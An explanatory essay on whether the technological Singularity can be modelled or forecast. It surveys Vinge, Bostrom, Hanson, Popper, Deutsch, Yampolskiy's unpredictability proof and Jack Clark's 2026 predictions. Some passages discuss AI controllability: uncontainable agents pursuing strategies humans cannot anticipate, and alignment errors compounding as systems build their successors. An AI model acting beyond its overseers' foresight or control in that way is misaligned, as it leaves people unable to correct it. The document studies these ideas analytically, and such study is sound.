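# Can the Singularity be modelled, or is it beyond prediction?

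## What the dispute is about

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical transition in which greater-than-human intelligence begins to drive technical progress. That intelligence could be a computer program, a human brain improved by implants or drugs, or a large network of people and machines. Most writers have in mind a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans, and groups of humans, at nearly all cognitive tasks.

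People have argued for decades about whether and when such a transition will come. A narrower argument is about how much we can predict. Some writers hold that nobody alive today can say anything useful about the world after the Singularity, because minds whose thinking we cannot follow will make the decisions that shape it. Others reply that this stops inquiry too early, and they offer models that draw conclusions about the transition from explicit assumptions. The disagreement is partly about evidence, but a good part of it arises because writers use the word "Singularity" for several different claims.

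### Where the word comes from

In *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)* (2011), Anders Sandberg of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute traced worry about the Singularity back to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. His longer survey, *An overview of models of technological singularity*, opens with two statements from the computer age. In one, from 1958, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology. Ulam wrote that progress seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

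The other statement is from the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design still better ones, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. The phrase now means any feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI systems and so speed up progress.

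Ulam's sentence is about how much would change, and Good's argument is about a loop. Neither man wrote that the future would be unforeseeable, though Ulam's adjective "essential" hints at it. In *What is a singularity?* (2014), the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder notes that "essential singularity" is a technical term in complex analysis. Her example is the function e^(−1/x) at x = 0. As x falls towards zero from above, the function and all its derivatives go to zero, and nothing becomes infinite. Someone who knew only these values at zero would extrapolate a flat line and be wrong, because the function rises as x increases. Hossenfelder infers that von Neumann meant a breakdown of predictability. He may have, but the inference rests on one phrase in Ulam's memory of a conversation.

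Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made foresight the central issue. In a symposium paper that circulates as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), he argued that minds beyond our own would make events impossible for humans to predict. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), he explained the word "singularity" by analogy with mathematics, as a place where some regularity is lost. He did not mean that anything becomes infinite. In a 1998 reply to critics, he had described it as a place where a smooth, simple model fails and some more complicated description becomes necessary, which is a much weaker claim than that no description will work.

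### One word, several claims

Vinge's critics were answering an invitation from the economist Robin Hanson. As Hanson, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, relates, he asked 34 people to comment on the idea; thirteen did, Vinge responded, and two weeks of open debate followed on the mailing list of the Extropians, a circle of technological optimists. One of the thirteen was the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who found at least three distinct things under the one name:

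- **Verticality**: technological development becomes extremely fast.
- **Superintelligence**: someone creates an intelligence greater than human.
- **Unpredictability**: people not only know little about the world after the transition, they cannot come to know it.

Bostrom thought Vinge believed all three claims (Verticality, Superintelligence and Unpredictability), but could not tell whether all three were part of the definition of the Singularity. If the first two turned out true and Unpredictability false, it would be unclear whether no Singularity had occurred or whether one had and Vinge was wrong about its nature. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question and wanted it settled only so that people would stop talking past one another.

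He doubted Unpredictability even assuming the other two hold. This is consistent, because speed and intelligence are properties of a process, while Unpredictability also depends on who is trying to forecast it. A chemist can estimate how much energy an explosion will release without being able to follow a single molecule through it. A year earlier, Bostrom (1997) had argued in a mailing-list message that if the Singularity is by definition the point past which prediction becomes meaningless, it varies with the observer. It would not occur for Bostrom at all if he found some meaningful prediction to make about the future of intelligence, even with change accelerating immensely around him. Getting from fast progress and superior minds to Unpredictability requires the further premise that a lesser mind can learn nothing useful about what a greater one will bring about, and the two camps disagree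 about that premise.

Vinge responded by reducing his claim to two points: that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that once it exists, progress will be "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past. He treated Verticality as a plausible side effect of superintelligence. Hanson was not satisfied, and complained in the posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) that many people expected big, fast change but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it. He eventually concluded that Vinge meant little more than that big changes would come with superhuman minds.

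Sandberg drew different distinctions, in a list that the Australian writer Damien Broderick passed on during the same exchange. In the Transcension, people use augmentation or uploading (copying a mind into a computer) to turn themselves into something completely different and unknowable. The Inflexion Point is the place on an S-shaped curve of progress where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow; on the standard curve it comes half-way to the ceiling. The Prediction Horizon is the date after which we can no longer predict or understand much of what is going on. Broderick observed that the Horizon resembles the Transcension only because of our ignorance. Our inability to predict or understand events does not imply that anything godlike is happening.

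A prediction horizon is a useful concept when defined more strictly, as the time after which a given observer can no longer say anything useful about a given question. These horizons vary widely in length. An investor may know nothing about share prices ten years from now and still know where the planets will be.

In his survey, Sandberg counted nine meanings of "Singularity". One was infinite progress at a finite date, which he thought few people, if any, found plausible. He also thought most of the literature fell into three groups, which match the three "schools" that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had described on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). Yudkowsky gave each school a modest core claim and a strong one.

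| School | Core claim | Strong claim | What follows for forecasting, if the strong claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential | One can date new technologies, AI included, with fair precision |
| Event Horizon | Minds better than human will create a future that differs in kind from the present | To know what a superhuman mind would do, one must be at least as intelligent | Nobody can predict anything after that point |
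| Intelligence Explosion | Intelligence produces technology, and technology that improves intelligence closes the loop | Each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size | Progress surges to superintelligence before physical limits stop it, not necessarily along a smooth curve |

The core claims support one another. They are that change accelerates, that smarter minds will make the world strange, and that such minds will go on to improve themselves. The strong claims conflict with one another. Yudkowsky's example is a forecaster who describes the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The forecaster is trying to predict what a mind smarter than his own will do, which the strong Event Horizon rules out. He also assumes that progress will keep its old pace,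 whereas the strong Intelligence Explosion predicts that it will by then run at the speed of transistors rather than neurons. The strong Intelligence Explosion also conflicts with the strong Event Horizon, because it predicts a surge that ends only near physical limits, which is a prediction about the world after the transition.

Later writers have mostly kept the ideas of fast change and superior minds but dropped unpredictability. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) began their case for an intelligence explosion by listing claims popularly tied to the word "singularity" that they would not defend. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the idea, describes the Singularity as a fundamental break in history, after which humanity's fate depends mostly on its dealings with artificial agents. His description leaves open how much anyone can foresee. According to AISafety.info's introductory article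 *What are the differences between a singularity*, people in AI alignment now rarely use the term because its use has been so inconsistent. The term causes the least confusion when it names only the transition. Yudkowsky's label, the event horizon thesis, can then refer to the separate claim that the world after the transition is impossible for present-day humans to foresee, not just difficult.

### Three things one might predict

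The question of whether the Singularity can be modelled may be about the path up to it, its speed and shape, or the world that follows.

Until the Singularity, people and companies decide what to build and how much to spend, and a forecaster can work from ordinary records of prices, computing power and test results. The forecast is still not easy, but it doesn't require predicting what a superior mind will do. Vinge attempted one himself in his 1998 reply. He imagined a future in which human-level AI never arrives because software's effectiveness grows only with the logarithm of hardware power, so that each tenfold gain in hardware adds the same fixed amount. He would bet on that future if programmers went on building large systems as deterministic engineering. He would expect the Singularity if the most powerful systems came to look more like animals, with behaviour that nobody had fully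 specified. The large neural networks of the 2020s, which engineers train on data instead of writing out rule by rule, are closer to this second kind of system.

The speed and shape of the transition are partly predictable. Sandberg distinguishes a local transition, in which one system or a small group pulls ahead, from a global one, in which the whole economy speeds up, and he allows for timescales from those of computers to those of history. In *Singularity*, a message to the mailing list, Vinge (1998) considered, for planning purposes, a sudden "hard takeoff", a gradual "soft takeoff" and the possibility that no Singularity happens, or none that anyone notices. Although he is the best-known advocate of unpredictability and called it foolish to bet, he ranked a very hard takeoff as most likely, followed by no Singularity at all because people never learn to manage the complexity of software.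 Human decisions and human laboratories set the pace at the start. Later the pace depends on what the new minds choose to work on and how well they do it, so forecasting it is difficult for the same reason as forecasting the world afterwards.

The event horizon thesis properly applies to the world after the Singularity. Vinge wrote in the same message that his claim did not specify or restrict the form of the post-human environment at all. A sound argument that this world is unpredictable may not undermine forecasts of the path to it, and a good record of forecasting that path tells us rather little about what comes after.

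### What "predictable" means

The physicist Michael Nielsen, another of Hanson's thirteen, argued that calling the future predictable means only that we do not assign equal probabilities to the different possible futures. Some events, such as tomorrow's sunrise, are nearly certain, but most predictions are about less certain things. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the available information justified a very high probability that he would.

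Under this definition, the event horizon thesis is a very strong claim. It is true only if nothing we know today favours one answer over another on any question about the world after the Singularity, so a single well-founded exception would refute it.

The definition also sets a low bar, since a forecaster can meet it by putting one outcome at 51 per cent and its opposite at 49, which is of no use to anyone. It also leaves open how to divide up the possibilities. Someone could treat "humanity survives" and "humanity dies out" as two futures, or split survival into ten variants. Giving all eleven cases equal odds would then make survival ten times as likely as extinction, without any reason for thinking so. Even a person who claims to know nothing must choose a division, and that choice partly determines the odds, as a model would. In practice, what matters is whether the odds are uneven enough,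 on important enough questions, to change what somebody would do.

Prediction and understanding are different, although Nielsen took Vinge's "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable". A patient who knows no pharmacology can correctly expect an aspirin to help a headache. Vinge's reduced claim, that progress will become less understandable, could therefore be true while a fair number of predictions still succeed. Nielsen added that understanding something does not necessarily make it predictable. He was unsure whether anyone could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would develop after such a transition, given how badly such forecasts go for existing societies.

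### The kinds of model

Those who think that something can be said have four main tools.

- A growth equation relates the rate of progress to what earlier progress has produced, such as knowledge, people or computers, and yields a curve over time.
- A limit states what no agent can do, however intelligent, because physics or mathematics forbids it.
- An inference from goals starts from what an agent wants and works out what it will probably bring about, without retracing its reasoning.
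- A scenario is a dated, specific account of one way events could go.

Growth equations mainly concern the speed of the transition, limits and goals the world after it, and scenarios the path. Coverage of these questions is uneven. In the version of his survey reprinted in *The Transhumanist Reader* (More and Vita-More, 2013), Sandberg remarked on a lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur. He thought this might be the most important problem in the field and also the hardest, since solving it seems to require understanding superhuman minds in general, or at least bounding their capacities and growth rates. Later work has addressed part of the problem. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) break the process into separate feedback loops, each with its own time lag, and ask how far AI could progress before it meets effective physical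 limits.

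## The case that nothing beyond superintelligence can be foreseen

If the event horizon thesis is true, most of these tools stop working after the Singularity. Its supporters give three arguments. One starts from the gap between a lesser mind and a greater one, another starts from the growth of knowledge, and the last is a short formal proof. Readers can easily confuse them because all three use the word "unpredictable" in their conclusions, but they rest on different premises and support conclusions of different strength.

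### The argument from greater minds

In *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*, Vinge recalls that he met the problem as a teenager. In 1962 he planned a story about the first man with a direct link between his mind and a computer, in which scientists would try the device on a chimpanzee before the hero. He wrote the chimpanzee's story first, as "Bookworm, Run!", and John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, bought it. When Vinge then tried something like the human version, Campbell rejected it. The letter began, in Vinge's account as reproduced in Arbital's *Vinge's Law*, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that authors should keep their supermen offstage, or show them only as children or in disguise.

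A fictional character can't have an idea that the author hasn't had first. An author can spend a month on a remark that the character makes in a second, or work out the solution to a mystery before the detective starts investigating. This makes the character quicker or better informed than the author, but it doesn't produce a plan that the author could never have thought of. A blogger replies, in Classics of Science Fiction's *If we can't imagine human superintelligence can we describe it in fiction* (2025), that Campbell had published stories about space travel decades before NASA existed. That is true, and writers can likewise describe a superintelligence from the outside, by its effects, but they have difficulty when the story has to include its decisions.

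Forecasters have the same difficulty as novelists, and the argument then runs as follows:

1. To foresee what an agent will do, a forecaster has to think of the option that the agent will choose.
2. A superintelligence will often choose options that no human has thought of.
3. Once superintelligence drives technical progress, the state of the world depends on those choices.
4. Humans today therefore cannot foresee the state of the world after that point.

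Vinge supports premise 2 with a comparison to animals. In his 1993 paper, he observed that animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection allows. Humans can try out "what ifs" in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that machines running such trials at much higher speed would put us in a regime as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. In a 2008 interview, which Orban published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (2024) after Vinge's death, he remarked that a goldfish could not understand the conversation he was having with his interviewer. He also pointed to Palaeolithic hunters, who must have looked unnaturally adaptable to the animals around them. A wild horse has instincts that help it survive a chase or an ambush, but none that help when hunters drive the whole herd towards a cliff.

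Speed alone would not create such a gap. Vinge called a mind merely faster than ours "weakly superhuman", and he thought many speculations about superintelligence went wrong by considering only this kind of mind. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight. He expected "strong superhumanity" to differ in kind from human intelligence, though he admitted it was hard to say precisely how.

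A gap in knowledge can have the same effect. In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019) borrows the term "strong cognitive uncontainability" from earlier work on AI safety. It describes an agent that knows facts we do not, and can use them to form strategies we would not recognise in advance as successful. One argument for expecting this is that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated the strategies of the twentieth, although both groups were human. On this view, it would be odd if ours were the first generation to know all the rules that matter.

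Vinge wrote in 1993 that the Singularity is a point where "our old models must be discarded". He said that writers of hard science fiction, who try to work out what technology may do, had already run into an opaque wall across the future. They had once set their galactic empires millions of years ahead, but now found that even their most careful extrapolations soon reached the unknowable. Vinge himself could offer "only analogies" for what would happen a month or two after the Singularity.

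Suppose a forecaster models an agent by listing its options and assigning them probabilities that add up to one. If the agent then does something that is not on the list, the model had given that action a probability of zero, and better data about the listed options would not have helped. The usual remedy is to add an entry for "something else" with probability q, which leaves 1 − q for the listed options to share. If q is 0.9, even the most likely listed option can have a probability of at most 0.1, and the model does not describe what happens in the nine cases in ten that fall outside the list. According to the argument from greater minds, q is close to one for any consequential decision a superintelligence makes.

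Growth equations have the same weakness, though it is harder to see. An equation that relates progress to the number of researchers and computers assumes that research will keep turning those inputs into results roughly as it does now, but a superior mind might find another way. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, gave advice consistent with this criticism. He warned his audience against trend extrapolations, "however sophisticated", and against any single grand projection. He recommended working out a variety of credible scenarios, but admitted that these do not cover all possible surprises.

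It is less clear how much the comparison with animals can support, and Vinge's wording varied. In a 1995 interview, kept in Elon University's archive of predictions, he called things "completely unknowable beyond that point". He told the interviewer Blaschke that the later world was "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side". By 2005 he claimed only that it was "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". The animal comparison makes this weaker claim plausible, but it is poor support for the absolute one, because it is a single case and we have no record of a lesser mind that could reason about probabilities and tried to forecast a greater one.

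The roboticist Hans Moravec raised another objection, which Vinge recounted to Orban. At a conference in 1982, Moravec agreed with everything Vinge had said except the word "singularity". He thought people who take part in the transition will find it smooth and intelligible, and told Vinge, "I intend to ride that curve". Vinge conceded that if humans become smarter along the way, his claims about unintelligibility may be moot. The objection doesn't refute the event horizon thesis, which is about people living now, but the thesis is less dramatic if the people who have to deal with each stage can foresee a fair amount of the next.

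### The argument from new knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper had no superhuman minds in view when he wrote the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, which came out as a book in 1957. His target was historicism, the belief that history follows laws from which a social science could predict its course. The core of his refutation has three steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of human history.
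2. No rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.
3. Nobody can therefore predict the future course of human history.

Premise 1 is hard to deny, since antibiotics and nuclear weapons have shaped the world. Popper thought premise 2 convincing in itself, because we "cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". For example, a physicist who could have predicted the content of special relativity in 1890 would already have had the theory, so nobody would have needed to discover it in 1905.

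Popper granted that this reasoning, though sound, was not a logical proof. He had published a proof elsewhere, which the preface only sketches, that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. A computer that tries to calculate what it will have worked out a year from now has to reproduce every step it will take in that year, including the steps of this very calculation. It therefore gets the answer only after the event, when it is no longer a prediction. Popper held that the result applies to predictors of any complexity, including societies of interacting predictors. A civilisation of people and AI systems would be such a society.

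He limited this conclusion. It allows predictions that certain developments will take place under certain conditions, such as those economists use to test their theories, and it rules out predicting history only to the extent that new knowledge influences history. It also concerns the content of discoveries, so a forecaster may have good grounds for expecting that researchers will settle some question, and roughly when, without knowing the answer. Similarly, a patient waiting for a biopsy result does not know what it will be, but knows that it will come within days and that it will be one of a few possibilities.

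Popper's reasoning does not depend on superintelligence and would have applied in 1457 as well as in 1957, so it cannot by itself show that the Singularity is a special boundary. Superintelligence would increase the pace of discovery. If a forecast about medicine stays useful for twenty years at the present rate of discovery, it would stay useful for only two if AI systems made discoveries ten times as fast. On this account, the prediction horizon for questions that depend on new knowledge gets steadily closer as research speeds up, with no single date at which prediction suddenly becomes impossible.

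The physicist David Deutsch built on Popper in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He reserves the word "prediction" for conclusions about the future that follow from good explanations, and uses "prophecy" for claims to know what is not yet knowable. One of his examples is Albert Michelson, who declared in 1894 that physicists had already found the more important fundamental laws, and that the chance of anyone ever supplanting them was exceedingly remote. Michelson was judging by the best physics of his day, which contained no information about what would replace it.

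Deutsch's distinction also challenges the definition of predictability that Nielsen used, that some futures are more probable than others. In Russian roulette the result is unknown, but we know all the possible results and can calculate the odds. Deutsch argues that we cannot do this for the future of civilisation, because the knowledge that will affect it does not exist yet, so we do not know the possible outcomes, let alone their probabilities. People in 1900, for example, had no conception of the internet, so they could not judge it likely or unlikely. Broderick (2012) asked whether the Singularity would likewise leave us without any set of possible histories to model.

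This goes further than Popper did, and it may go too far. In an earlier book, *The Fabric of Reality*, Deutsch pointed out that even the colour of the Sun billions of years from now depends on what intelligent life has learned and chosen to do by then. If any possible influence of future knowledge turned a forecast into prophecy, almost every long-range forecast would count as prophecy. In practice the influence is sometimes large and sometimes negligible, and forecasters have to judge which. They can predict next year's eclipses, for example, because the chance that someone will learn to move the Moon by then is negligible.

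Deutsch is an awkward ally for Vinge because he holds that humans are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that anyone can explain. In *The Beginning of Infinity* he applied this to the Singularity and concluded that machines may do the human kind of thinking faster and with more working memory, but will not think in a way that humans cannot understand. In Vinge's terms, Deutsch accepts weak superhumanity and denies that strong superhumanity is possible. On this view, the goldfish comparison fails because a goldfish cannot follow any explanation, whereas a person who can follow one can follow them all, given enough time and help.

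Even if a human could in principle understand any explanation "given enough time", no one alive could work through one that took ten thousand years. Deutsch's claim is also about understanding discoveries after they are made, and both he and Popper deny that anyone can have them beforehand. Someone who accepts Deutsch's whole position would therefore expect the world after the Singularity to be intelligible to those who live in it and have it explained to them, but would not expect us to be able to describe it now.

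### Yampolskiy's proof

The vaguest part of the argument from greater minds is the step from "smarter than us" to "unpredictable by us". Yampolskiy offers a proof of that step, by contradiction. Set out line by line, it is this:

1. A superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
2. Suppose that some person can accurately predict its decisions.
3. That person can then make the same decisions as the superintelligence.
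4. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
5. Line 4 contradicts line 1, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

The proof works only if the supposition in line 2 concerns all decisions. If a person predicts only a few of them correctly, that person has not matched the superintelligence, and line 4 does not follow. The proof therefore shows that the person's predictions are wrong in at least one situation, which is a far weaker conclusion than that they are wrong in all of them. For example, any careful child could list the moves a superintelligence would make at noughts and crosses. Yampolskiy's own statement of the result is correctly limited, since he claims only that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions.

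Line 3 also holds only if the person makes the prediction unaided. Someone who ran an exact copy of the system could read its decisions off the copy without becoming any smarter. This shows that a person can predict a system's decisions without matching its intelligence, though that helps little if the only way to learn what a superintelligence will do is to run one.

Being unable to predict an action does not mean being unable to predict its result. If R(a) is the state of the world that action a brings about, a forecaster can be wrong about f(s) and right about R(f(s)), because many different actions can lead to the same state. A client cannot say which precedents a good lawyer will cite, but he can still reasonably expect to win a strong case. Yampolskiy accepts the point. The developers of IBM's quiz-playing program Watson, and of the programs that beat the best humans at chess and Go,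 did not know what their systems would do at each turn, but they could predict that the systems would try to win. He adds that unpredictability "does not imply that better-than-random statistical analysis is impossible", and *On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats both the proof and this caveat. The proof therefore does not make the future any less predictable by Nielsen's standard, which requires only uneven odds.

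Yampolskiy relates his result to older work on computation. Rice's theorem states that no general method can decide, for every program, whether it will show a given non-trivial behaviour. The physicist Stephen Wolfram argued that some processes are "computationally irreducible", meaning that the only way to learn what they will do is to run them. Both claims apply to unintelligent programs as well as intelligent ones, so they do not support the view that greater intelligence brings a special kind of unpredictability. They are also compatible with prediction at a coarser scale. Yampolskiy himself cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change by simple local rules. They built simplified versions of some irreducible automata that reproduced the large-scale behaviour without the small-scale detail.

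He also proposes measuring an agent's unpredictability by "Bayesian surprise", the distance between an observer's beliefs before and after seeing what the agent does. As a rule of thumb, he takes this surprise to grow in proportion to the gap in intelligence between them. He does not derive this rule from anything more basic, and noughts and crosses is a counterexample, because players of very different intelligence will choose the same option when it is plainly the best.

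The proof does rule out predicting every action a superintelligence will take, so nobody can approve such a system as safe by checking in advance everything it will do. Yampolskiy concludes that perfectly safe AI is impossible but that safer AI is possible, "because we are able to make some predictions about AIs we design". A scenario that narrates a superintelligence's individual moves will almost certainly get some of them wrong, but the proof doesn't rule out a model that predicts only where those moves lead. Getting from Yampolskiy's conclusion to the event horizon thesis would require showing that the results are as hard to foresee as the actions, which premise 3 of the argument from greater minds takes for granted.

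### The view in 2026

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, holds a version of this thesis. In *Automating AI Research*, published in a May 2026 issue of his newsletter *Import AI*, he estimated a chance of about 60 per cent that an AI system will be able to train its own successor with no human involved by the end of 2028. He gave 30 per cent for 2027. If this happens, he wrote, "we will cross a Rubicon into a nearly-impossible-to-forecast future".

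He bases the date on ordinary trend data. Anthropic, for instance, regularly asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small language model. The average speed-up rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. He considers the future unforeseeable only beyond the point where such records end.

On 20 May, some two weeks after that issue, Clark gave a lecture at Oxford. The printed version, Clark (2026), in *Reckoning with the future; and a singularity story*, contains a list of dated predictions:

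- **November 2026:** AI systems are good enough at biology to matter both for advancing science and for the spread of bioweapons.
- **April 2027:** a team of humans and an AI system make a discovery that will later win a Nobel Prize.
- **November 2027:** companies that run without people take in tens of millions of dollars in revenue.
- **April 2028:** two-legged robots begin to do useful work alongside human tradespeople.
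- **December 2028:** AI systems can design their own successors without help.

Clark's month-by-month forecast is mostly consistent with his claim that the future is nearly impossible to predict, because the last entry on his list is the event he had called the Rubicon. Everything before it happens while people still set the pace, so records of past progress are some guide. The December date agrees with his estimate of a 60 per cent chance by the end of that year.

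Clark allowed a 30 per cent chance that the threshold would come in 2027. The robots he predicted for April 2028 would then belong to the future he considers nearly impossible to forecast, but he did not make that prediction conditional on the threshold coming later.

Clark also makes predictions about what happens after the threshold. In the lecture he warned that if AI systems begin to improve themselves, anything he might predict "would sound truly crazy". He then predicted that a machine economy would split off from the human one, much computation would move to data centres in space, and things that used to take ten years would take one. The earlier essay contains a small model of what could happen after self-improvement begins. In it, a technique for keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions is 99.9 per cent accurate, and the errors compound each time a system builds its successor.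 The accuracy after n generations is then 0.999 to the power n, which is about 95 per cent after 50 generations and roughly 60 per cent after 500. The assumption that errors compound in this way may well be wrong, but it is explicit and leads to a conclusion about that period, which Clark thought worth worrying about.

The two texts are consistent, then, if "nearly impossible to forecast" means that dates and details become unreliable once AI systems build their successors, but they conflict with the event horizon thesis, which would leave him no reason to think a machine economy more likely than not. Vinge's 1993 paper shows the same pattern. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030, and he had only analogies for what would follow. He nevertheless named human extinction as one possibility and thought that a post-human world would still have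 plenty of uses for human-level automation.

Clark makes predictions because he fears that societies that ignore where AI is heading will have to react too late, as they did to the exponential spread of COVID. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, sees a related danger in the belief that the future beyond an imagined event horizon is "not just unknown, but unknowable". It says people who believe this come to glorify speed and treat haste as a virtue. Both concerns are reasons to want to know what can be foreseen, but neither is evidence about it. Clark's dated predictions will provide some evidence about the near side of the horizon, starting in November 2026. His guesses about the far side have no dates, so they could remain unfulfilled for a long time without being proved wrong.

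## The case against calling the future unknowable

In the 1990s, conversations about the Singularity ranged so widely that people rarely examined any one version of the idea for long. Hanson organised the 1998 exchange to focus discussion on Vinge's claims. He invited I. J. Good and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, but neither was among the thirteen who sent comments. Before the open debate began on 6 September, Hanson told the Extropians' mailing list that Vinge and the commentators would receive every message with "singularity" in its subject line (*Vinge Discussion will be 9/6-19*, 1998). He also passed on Vinge's warning that school commitments might make his replies slow or brief.

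In Vinge's earlier conversations, people had mostly doubted that anyone could build a machine as intelligent as a human. The most frequent objection in these comments was to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

### When "we cannot predict" ends the discussion

In the exchange, Broderick quoted Sandberg's objection that many discussions end once somebody says we cannot predict anything about the world after the Singularity, just as religious believers end them with "It is the Will of God". Sandberg thought the Transcension, in which people become something unknowable, was the most dangerous way to picture the Singularity because it is so overwhelming that people easily come to see it as destiny and feel helpless. Hanson repeated the complaint, added that many of Vinge's fans regularly rebuked others for attempting any analysis, and asked Vinge to rebuke the fans. Vinge did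 not rebuke them, but replied that he liked to speculate about superhumans despite his intuition that they are unknowable, and that if the transition is gradual, doing so is "a matter of life and death".

A defender of the event horizon thesis can answer that a belief may discourage research and still be true. In the nineteenth century, mathematicians proved that no method using only a compass and an unmarked straightedge can trisect every angle, which gave people good reason to stop looking for one. But the proof specified exactly what was impossible and under which rules, and any angle can still be trisected with a marked ruler. Nobody in 1998 had a comparable proof that the world after the Singularity is unforeseeable, and Yampolskiy's later proof covers only a superintelligence's exact decisions. Sandberg's complaint leaves open whether the thesis is true, but it puts the burden of proof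 on those who want to stop asking. It makes sense to keep trying to answer a particular question until they can show that it has no answer.

### Why a goldfish does not understand us

Hanson criticised Vinge's comparison with animals, which he read as placing all minds on a single ladder of intelligence and assuming that no creature can understand another well above it. Hanson thought this ignored findings about minds from computer science, neuroscience and the study of animal behaviour. Theories of language, logic and computation draw a sharp line between systems general enough to express a wide range of claims and far more restricted ones. On his account, a goldfish fails to understand us because it cannot think abstractly about anything, including other goldfish. Our ancestors crossed the line when they acquired general language. After that, how well one mind can grasp the general nature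 of another depends mainly on how much it knows about minds.

Part of Hanson's evidence was his claim that some "really stupid" computer programs could understand almost anything that people explained to them in enough detail, and that CYC, a program stocked with common-sense knowledge, needed much less explanation. This is weak evidence, because a program can store a sentence about trade and draw inferences from it without understanding trade in the sense that his argument requires. His distinction between the limits of a person and those of humanity is stronger, since groups already manage systems that no member fully understands. He granted that the most competitive new minds might require concepts that nobody has yet, but he saw no reason to think that people could not develop those concepts or learn them from somebody else, since they had learned a lot about quantum computers within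 a few years of taking them seriously.

In *Incomprehensible Minds*, a message from that July, Hanson had noted a complaint among older researchers in the sciences of mind that each generation reinvents the same concepts under new names. If superhuman minds are incomprehensible, researchers may keep reinventing these concepts because minds like ours cannot grasp the important ones. Nobody can rule that out, but a simpler explanation is that they return to the same concepts because those concepts are useful.

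Later work supports Hanson's objection to the ladder. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of "savant" AI, which is superhuman in some restricted applications and far below human ability in others. Schneider criticises the assumption that AI progresses in a straight line from narrow systems to human-level ones and then to superintelligence. If minds can be this uneven, we can't tell whether we could understand one just from its outperforming us at some tasks. But this unevenness also gives Hanson's opponents some support, because a mind with an unfamiliar mix of strengths may be harder to predict than an improved version of our own.

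People may be able to understand an idea once someone explains it and still be unable to think of it first. This is the best answer to Hanson, and it also limits Deutsch's claim about universal explainers. The Romans had general language and were as intelligent as we are, but no Roman could have used calculus to forecast anything. Hanson's reply therefore does not refute the premise that a superintelligence will often choose options that no human has thought of. It does undermine the goldfish analogy as an argument that we can know nothing about such a mind, because unlike a goldfish, we can reason about minds in general.

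In the list discussion, the programmer Hal Finney accepted the animal comparison but drew a different lesson from it. He asked whether insects, which do not understand anything in our sense, have built-in models of the world that work when they deal with humans. Butterflies avoid large animals, which serves them well because some people try to catch them. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have thrived among us without predicting anything about human art or politics. Finney inferred that we could likewise draw some simple conclusions about how posthumans will behave, at the level of detail we can understand.

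A defender of unknowability can reply that lice became fitted to live with people through natural selection, not foresight, as those whose "predictions" failed died out over many generations. Vinge's wild horses had no chance to adapt this way before hunters first drove a herd over a cliff, and humans will have none before the first Singularity. Finney's example shows that a lesser mind can have a rough and useful model of a greater one, but not that we can obtain such a model in advance.

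Hanson thought that our vision of the future fades into a fog of possibilities, as it always has, with no sharp horizon, and that new kinds of mind may thicken the fog somewhat. The practical difference between this fog and Vinge's wall depends on the speed of change. If change is slow, we can see further as we go, but if it is fast enough, the fog might as well be a wall. Hanson thought most thoughtful people would agree that we can hardly envision what our descendants will become after another billion years of improving their technology. He considered Vinge's suggestion radical because it held that a comparable change could follow within a few years of the first superhuman AI. Hanson doubted that the transition would be so fast, partly because research tasks get harder as the easy gains run out.

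### Whether anyone could steer

Bostrom argued that if we can know nothing about the world after the Singularity, we cannot anticipate how our present actions will affect it, and so have no reason to try to make the Singularity go well. People who hold the thesis seldom mention this consequence. To prefer one action to another for the sake of that future world, a person has to expect it to lead to a better outcome. Someone with no such expectations could not say, for example, that careful testing of AI systems is more likely than carelessness to turn out well.

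Someone who believes the future is unknowable might accept this consequence, since a claim can be unwelcome and still be true. They would still have reasons to act that concern only the time before the Singularity, such as preventing a war. A rule of caution could even justify avoiding the Singularity, on the grounds that a familiar world is better than one that might be terrible. But this rule would give no reason to choose one way of going through the Singularity over another, because if nothing is known about what comes after, the worst possible outcome is the same in every case.

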